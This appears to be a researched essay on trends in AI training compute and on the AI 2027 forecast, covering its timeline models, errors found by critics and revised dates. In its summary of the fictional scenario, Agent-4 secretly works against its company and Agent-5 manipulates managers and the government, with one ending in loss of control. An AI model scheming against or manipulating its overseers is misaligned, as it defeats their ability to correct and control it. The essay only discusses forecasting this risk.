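According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier analysis fitted separate lines to all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the best models within leading companies. All showed growth of 4× to 5× a year, which Epoch AI recommended as a baseline before allowing for bottlenecks.

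To project the trend forward, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) splits the compute of the largest run into three parts:

C = I × P × T

Training compute is the product of the cost of the hardware, the operations per second that each dollar of hardware delivers in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Spending on hardware has grown about 3× a year. Epoch AI expects operations per second per dollar to grow about 1.3× a year and run length about 1.13×. Together these give growth of 4.4× a year, close to the 4.6× in Epoch AI's median scenario. Most of the growth comes from companies spending more, so the projection depends heavily on investors staying willing to pay.

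Epoch AI estimates the number of models above a threshold in two more steps. It first looks at how the sizes of past training runs were distributed relative to the largest run of their time, and assumes that future runs will be distributed similarly. It then samples as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to publish, and counts those above the threshold. Models built on the same base model count once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, are a single entry.

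These were the results in May 2025:

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | The same by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 2029 | $30bn |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 2028 | $200bn |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 2027 | $1tn |

In the median scenario, the first models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10²⁶. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, which would put the first above 10²⁷ in 2026.

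Epoch AI checked its projections against physical limits and found that the projected runs would together need an implausibly large amount of power in 2030. It therefore cut the cost of the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Power looked like much less of a problem in 2026, because all the notable training runs together would need about 1 gigawatt (GW), while AI data centres worldwide already had about 11 GW in 2024. Epoch AI also judged that public training data probably wouldn't run out before 2030. Its report *AI in 2030* concludes that growth can continue to the end of the decade, and lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for it to slow.

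Chips may become the tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year. Epoch AI explains that the leading companies can expand their compute faster than that for a while because others probably still own most AI compute. Once the leading companies hold most of it, their growth will depend on total production, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

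### Why reasoning training had to slow down

Developers first pretrain a reasoning model to predict text, then train it with reinforcement learning as part of post-training. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute for reasoning training, the second stage, couldn't keep growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3, when it rose tenfold in a few months. This compute is part of total training compute, so it can't grow faster than the total for long.

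If reasoning training starts at 1% of a model's training compute and grows 10× every four months, while total training compute for the largest models grows 4× a year, reasoning training would take up the whole total in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI likewise expected the rapid growth to end within perhaps a year.

That forecast was about compute, and a slowdown in reasoning compute need not slow capability by the same amount. Growth in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the score has kept rising by about 14 points a year.

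### From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023, 3.8 years before the end of 2026. At 5× a year, compute grows by a factor of 5^3.8, or about 450:

2 × 10²⁵ × 450 ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Projected training compute is 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it grows 4× a year and 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grows 6× a year. This small difference in the growth rate changes the projection more than fourfold in less than four years.

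The projection also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Growth of 5× a year from there gives 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026.

### What a one-gigawatt cluster could do in 100 days

The second calculation starts from hardware and needs five assumptions:

- One gigawatt, including cooling, runs a million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.)
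- Each H100-equivalent can do 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision.
- The run achieves 40% of that, the middle of the 20% to 60% range that Epoch AI uses.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- The whole cluster works on one model.

The result is

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 20% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, and with 60% it would be 5.2 × 10²⁷. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly double the estimate, because the chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Reinforcement learning would lower it, because it tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. The power assumption is probably cautious for the newest chips, which do more work per watt than an H100.

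A comparison with *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) suggests the method is about right. The largest data center when Lee wrote was Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, with 370,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 19 GPT-4-sized runs a month under the same assumptions.

A company could therefore reach the lower end of the trend for 2026 with a single gigawatt site, but only by using the whole site to train one model for more than three months. A run of 9 × 10²⁷ would take about 260 days.

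### The 4 × 10²⁷ model in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4, by around the end of 2025. Starting from GPT-4, training compute would reach that level around the end of June 2026 if it grew 5× a year, or around the end of February if it grew 6× a year. The scenario was therefore somewhat ahead of Epoch AI's trend. It was also ahead of actual training runs. In February 2026 its authors estimated that no run had clearly used more compute than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

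Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is an eighth of the scenario's figure. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are both uncertain, so it is hard to say which model used more. By any reasonable reading, the scenario's claim about the size of training runs was wrong for the date it gave, but that alone doesn't mean the scenario was wrong about what AI could do.

### What Anthropic disclosed

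On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders can't assume that OpenAI's or xAI's runs are equally small.

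The limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. If the count had excluded reinforcement learning, a small pretraining run could have met the limit even if a much larger second stage followed.

But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, counting 8-bit operations. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated chip time, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and now thinks the training used 16-bit operations.

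A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small for current data centres. The one-gigawatt cluster in the calculation above would finish it in less than three days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

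Much of the remaining compute serves customers or runs experiments. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. A company's total spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

### How far the old estimates can be trusted

Anthropic's disclosure shows a weakness in how outsiders estimate compute. To find models that might have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searches leaderboards for scores at least as high as those of models known to have used that much. Because this method relies partly on scores, models from a company with unusually good algorithms can seem to have used more compute than they did.

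Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labelled the estimate speculative. Kaplan's statement makes this figure less likely, since most of the models that followed used under 10²⁶ FLOP, but doesn't directly contradict it because the statement covers only models from 2026.

The disclosure probably matters less for the long-run growth rate. If the newest estimates on a six-year trend line were three times too high, correcting them would lower the growth rate from 5× a year to about 4.2×, which is still within Epoch AI's interval. The extrapolation from GPT-4 to the end of 2026 would fall by half, to about 4.5 × 10²⁷. That correction would be too large if the biggest runs belonged to other companies, because the estimates for those companies may be better.

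Counts of models near a threshold are more sensitive to errors in compute estimates. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that actually used 9 × 10²⁵ should not be counted as above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's median of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 may therefore be too high, even if developers released as many strong models as it expected. Counts based on outside estimates may also be too high.

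The same problem affects the RAND Forecasting Initiative question on whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The question resolves on the developer's statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate, whether confident or speculative. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the size of the run and Epoch AI's estimate of it. An overestimate could produce a "yes" when no run was that large, and a run that did reach 10²⁷ FLOP could go unnoticed if its developer didn't disclose it.

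### Did companies build the clusters?

Forecasts about compute often conflate three claims, even though the evidence for each is very different: that companies would build enormous clusters, that a single training run would use one of these clusters, and that capability would depend on the size of that run.

Companies did build the clusters, and according to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The last column of this table applies the assumptions from the gigawatt example.

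| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google Goodnight | 2.0 million | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

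Lee had expected Colossus 2 to more than double the late-2025 record by the end of 2026, and it has quadrupled that record. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt. A site that size takes about two years to build, so most of what will open in 2027 is already under construction.

Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site is behind the schedule Lee expected. Lee forecast that it could complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, which would take about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. A later Epoch AI timeline projects 890,000 H100-equivalents there in February 2027, and no site reaching 4.3 million by January 2028.

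Doubling every seven months amounts to only 3.3× growth a year. If training runs also get 13% longer each year, training compute grows 3.7× a year, still below the central trend of 5×. To stay on that trend, developers would have to link several sites, use simpler arithmetic, or lengthen their runs much faster.

### Has one run used a whole cluster?

No public evidence shows a training run close to these limits. Colossus 2 could produce ten times Grok 4's estimated compute in 100 days, but a company need not use all its chips to train one model. Competition also encourages companies to release models often, and a cluster occupied by a four-month run can't be used for experiments that might improve the next model.

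Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times the compute of the previous one. Continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI was alarmed that the huge GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

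### Does capability depend on the size of the run?

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's figures, which help to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the table's capability index, as it does on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
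|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss and scores ten points above GPT-4o. But o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. In this comparison, reinforcement learning helped about twice as much as better pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses, though their scores rise from 130 to 140.

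A developer therefore doesn't need a record-sized run to build a record-setting model, so the strong form of the claim is false. The weaker claim that a larger run tends to produce a better model, given the same algorithms, is still true. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a great deal of compute.

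### Late or no longer needed?

The missing run may just be late. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to scale up post-training on a smaller model, and would probably return to larger runs afterwards. GPT-6 is now out, but companies usually keep their training compute secret, so this forecast is hard to check. Anthropic similarly said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

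Construction timing supports this view. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected the first site to reach a million H100-equivalents in July. A 100-day training run that started there on 1 July would have ended in October, with reinforcement learning and safety testing still to come, so the resulting model might well not appear until 2027.

Some of the delay may be deliberate. Nesov cites Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run until January 2027, as part of its proposals for slowing frontier development, and guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be enough for a "yes" on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, but only if the model came out by the end of May. Nesov, who supports the "late" view, had previously expected a frontier model in 2027 to use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

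The other explanation is that reinforcement learning and better algorithms have made the giant run unnecessary, at least for now. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has moved some way towards this view. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that post-training alone could lead relatively efficiently to a Superhuman AI Researcher. This means AI that a company would choose to rely on over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

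But pretraining itself hasn't stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 models. It reports that since about February 2026, loss on a test set drawn from the company's own code has fallen seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs, better algorithms or better data could have caused this, but the loss figures don't include the compute behind each model, so they aren't enough to identify the cause.

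Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for the algorithmic explanation, at least for Anthropic. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. A threefold gain would let a company match an older model with a third of the compute, or train a better model by using the same methods on a larger run. Algorithmic progress can therefore explain why the giant run hasn't been needed so far, but companies still have a reason to attempt one.

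## The AI 2027 scenario and the models behind it

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By December 2027, OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story came with statistical models of when AI would take over coding and how fast AI would progress after that. Critics then found errors that had made the models' dates too early.

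### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he published a shorter scenario that anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning and American controls on chip exports. The co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had both worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

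Kokotajlo and colleagues began AI 2027 by writing the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story splits in October 2027, after researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that their newest AI is working against them. In one ending the company carries on and loses control of its AIs, and in the other it slows down.

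When the project began in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept the earlier date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because rewriting the story would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The original front page mentioned the later medians only in a footnote, which *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* reproduces.

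Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose what it considered most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. The story also needed many specific details, each of which the team knew was unlikely.

### The predictions

The last column of this table shows how fast OpenBrain's algorithms improve, compared with the same company working without AI.

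| Date | Main events | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or add up expenses but are unreliable; coding agents sometimes save hours or days | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding; AI companies' revenues have tripled over 2025; OpenBrain's security can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers | 1.5× |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research around one company, DeepCent, about six months behind OpenBrain | |
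| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work; the Pentagon starts to hire OpenBrain | 2× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering; OpenBrain keeps it secret | 3× |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4× |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10× |
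| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces artificial general intelligence and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 | |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone | 25× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms any human at AI research and secretly works against the company | 50× |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals the problem; the government joins a committee to oversee OpenBrain | |
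| November 2027 | Agent-5 is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has artificial superintelligence | |

In the scenario, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, in March 2027. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because the company still has to choose and run good experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in compute, so overall progress is only about twice as fast.

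AI 2027 describes its predictions up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI's own contribution to research starts to compound in 2027. During that year, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

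### Extending the time-horizon trend

Everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the leading company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

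The simpler of their two models extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
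| Chance that doubling times stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Companies' internal lead over their public models | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

Most of these are medians of wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. The program picks a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

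Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real work that takes the best engineers about six months. On METR's scale, the equivalent requirement is ten years, partly because the people METR times are slower than the best engineers.

At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's level of 1.5 months is 250 hours, about ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's level of ten years takes a little over 16 doublings. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the trend would reach Jurkovic's level in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. The adjustments for cost, speed and internal models move Lifland's date to mid-2031.

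The actual model gives much earlier dates because it also assumes that AI will speed up the research behind each doubling. With Lifland's median inputs and no other acceleration, it gives a date of September 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The assumed speedup from AI therefore brings the date forward by nearly three years. If each doubling also takes 10% less time than the last, the date is January 2027.

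### Why shrinking doubling times end at a fixed date

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the next two take 4.05 and about 3.65 months. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As the number of doublings n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches, but never exceeds, 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Time with constant doublings | Time with shrinking doublings |
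|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 months | 43.1 months |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 months | 44.3 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Starting from March 2025, this curve passes every horizon by December 2028, even without counting any help from AI. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. That disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each doubling is faster than the last.

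### Starting from a benchmark and adding the gaps

The second model starts with METR's RE-Bench tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic consider the tasks saturated at a score of 1.5, which they estimate is about what the best human would achieve. An S-curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges, and Lifland's was much wider, with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031.

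An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from replacing a company's programmers, because the benchmark's tasks are short, are scored automatically and don't require knowledge of a large codebase. The forecasters therefore estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close each remaining gap. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, supplied its own estimates for the same forecasting model.

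| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
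| Sum of medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date from the model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast, with outside factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The sums are only approximate, because medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly. The model adds the gaps within each simulation, then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this method has a poor record because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply on the same page is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming, but that the warning deserves attention. The "anything else" row is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, and FutureSearch's figure for it is nearly three times Lifland's.

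### Why FutureSearch expected later dates

FutureSearch expected month-long projects to come sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but thought AI would take much longer to handle vague instructions and large codebases. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists FutureSearch's reasons for adding another year to the model's date: governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and leading companies might stumble or might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

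In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch still considered a superhuman coder in March 2027 unlikely, but was less sure that the obstacles would delay one for so long. It also found several recent events uncomfortably close to the story, including the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. That ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from training specifically to hack, much as Agent-1's does in the story. But FutureSearch saw little sign of the major role that the story gives China.

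These resemblances are weak evidence about the date of a superhuman coder. A dispute over a military contract is almost no evidence of how soon AI will handle a vague request in a large codebase, which was FutureSearch's largest gap. The resemblances seem to justify changing the forecast date by about one year at most.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model covers the steps after the superhuman coder. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need without help from AI or additional compute. They divide that time by how much AI speeds up research, a factor that grows as the AI improves.

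AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that AI research would go 25× faster with a Superhuman AI Researcher and 250× faster with a "superintelligent AI researcher", one vastly better than the best human. Human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from the first to the second. That work would take nine months at a constant 25× and four weeks at 250×. If the speed-up rises from 25× to 250× by the same percentage for each unit of progress, the step takes 3.6 months, compared with three months in the AI 2027 scenario.

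The next step, to artificial superintelligence, would take humans alone 95 years, and the speed-up rises from 250× to 2,000×. The same calculation gives about two months, compared with one month in the story. But the 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 to a million years. The model's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Such a wide range gives little support to any particular month, but it does show that the authors weren't claiming to know one.

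### Would bottlenecks slow it down?

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. A shortage of compute could slow AI progress, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories could slow AI's effects on the economy. With both, AI would improve a little, automate a little more of the economy, and then improve again, over several decades.

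AI 2027 answers the first point by arguing that better researchers get more from the same compute, as researchers have already done by improving algorithms. But they made those improvements while their supply of compute was growing several-fold a year. That record doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if AI researchers became a hundred times more productive and compute grew only at its usual rate.

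The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the second objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Faster invention doesn't remove the delays in the two later stages, especially where mistakes can kill people.

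They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In AI 2027, by contrast, Agent-5 manipulates OpenBrain's managers and the government. The doubt about forecasting is harder to defend now that AI systems match or beat top human forecasters on many questions.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the scenario's rapid economic changes but a weaker one to its early research milestones, because OpenBrain uses its AI internally and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. A critic who wants to rule out the acceleration also has to show that something inside the company, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, would hold research back.

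Narayanan and Kapoor later published a statement of common ground with several of the scenario's authors. They agreed that AI will behave much like a normal technology until there is a far more capable system, which they called strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that it might not arrive this decade. Both groups thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how likely strong AGI is in the near future.

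### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the timeline models. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) rejected most of it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, but they acknowledged several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them.

One criticism was that the forecasting models gave too much weight to shrinking doubling times. METR had tested few AI models, and titotal showed that many curves fit the results but lead to very different dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but now thought shrinking doubling times deserved more weight than the original 45%.

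Their main argument is that METR measures time horizons against people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length could reach an infinite horizon. For example, an AI that succeeds at 90% of tasks regardless of length has an infinite 80% horizon. An AI can only reach an infinite horizon if doubling times shrink. They also argue that planning and correcting mistakes are useful in all long tasks, so it might be easier for an AI to double its horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 than from one minute to two.

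These are reasons to expect doublings to speed up eventually, but they don't show that each one takes 10% less time than the one before, starting in March 2025. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which would mean the curve speeds up too early.

titotal also noticed that changing the starting horizon has almost no effect on the date when the curve becomes infinite. Someone could replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the limit would still be 45 months. The AI would spend 44 of those months getting to 15 minutes, then pass every longer horizon in the last one.

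Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on the AI's ability rather than the date. That removes the absurd result, but it also makes the forecast rely heavily on the current doubling time, which was hard to measure. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity in January 2031 with a first doubling of 7 months, and in February 2028 with one of 3.5 months.

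A further problem came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had slowed research down in earlier years, which made no sense. The cause was an error in how the program estimated AI's help between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland had put the speed-up at 1.1× at the start and 8.5× at the end. The program made it 3.06× at the halfway point, when Lifland had intended 1.87×. Correcting this moved the median date nine months later. (The 8.5× is itself about twice the speed-up that the story gives for March 2027.)

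The authors had also published a graph of rising time horizons that didn't come from either model. They meant it as a simplified illustration in which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, but a second programming error made the curve rise too fast in 2025. Alexander and Kokotajlo then cited new METR results as support for the forecast because the results fell near this curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo later apologised. They added that the model's real central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked like even stronger support for early dates. That may be true, but readers couldn't check it from the graph.

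Another critic, Peter Johnson, also contributed corrections, and the authors added a few of their own. Together, all these changes moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base important decisions on such a poorly supported model. Lifland responds that some decisions depend on AI forecasts whether or not people make them explicit. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. An explicit model can help, but a median that moves by more than two years after outsiders check the code is a poor reason to plan around one particular year. Lifland's judgement held up better than the program. In April 2025 Lifland's overall forecast was already 2030, partly to allow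 for whatever the models had left out.

### The replacement model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, which produces the Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires what the project calls "research taste", the judgement to choose and interpret experiments, at the level of the best human researchers. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. The new model drops RE-Bench, and its authors now basically agree with titotal that the benchmark served little purpose in the old timeline model.

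With Lifland's median inputs and shrinking doubling times, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Four changes account for the five years:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons will grow | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year later |
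| Research now depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour | about 1 year later |

Part of the second change accounts for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The last change adds the compute bottleneck that critics had emphasised.

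The new model also gives a lower probability of a very fast takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 30% less time than the previous one. Without a limit on intelligence, the speed-up would therefore become infinite by a fixed date, by the same arithmetic that produces an infinite time horizon. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste is improving. Doubling times shrink in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as in the old model. In the other simulations, growth in compute can still produce superintelligence, but usually more slowly.

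Much of the model still depends on guesses. With Lifland's inputs, it gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

titotal's question about the shape of the curve also remains important. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing shrinking doubling times with constant ones moves the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. If the constant doubling time is the roughly four months seen since 2024, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady doubling from the start of a rise towards infinity.

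## Grading the scenarios against events

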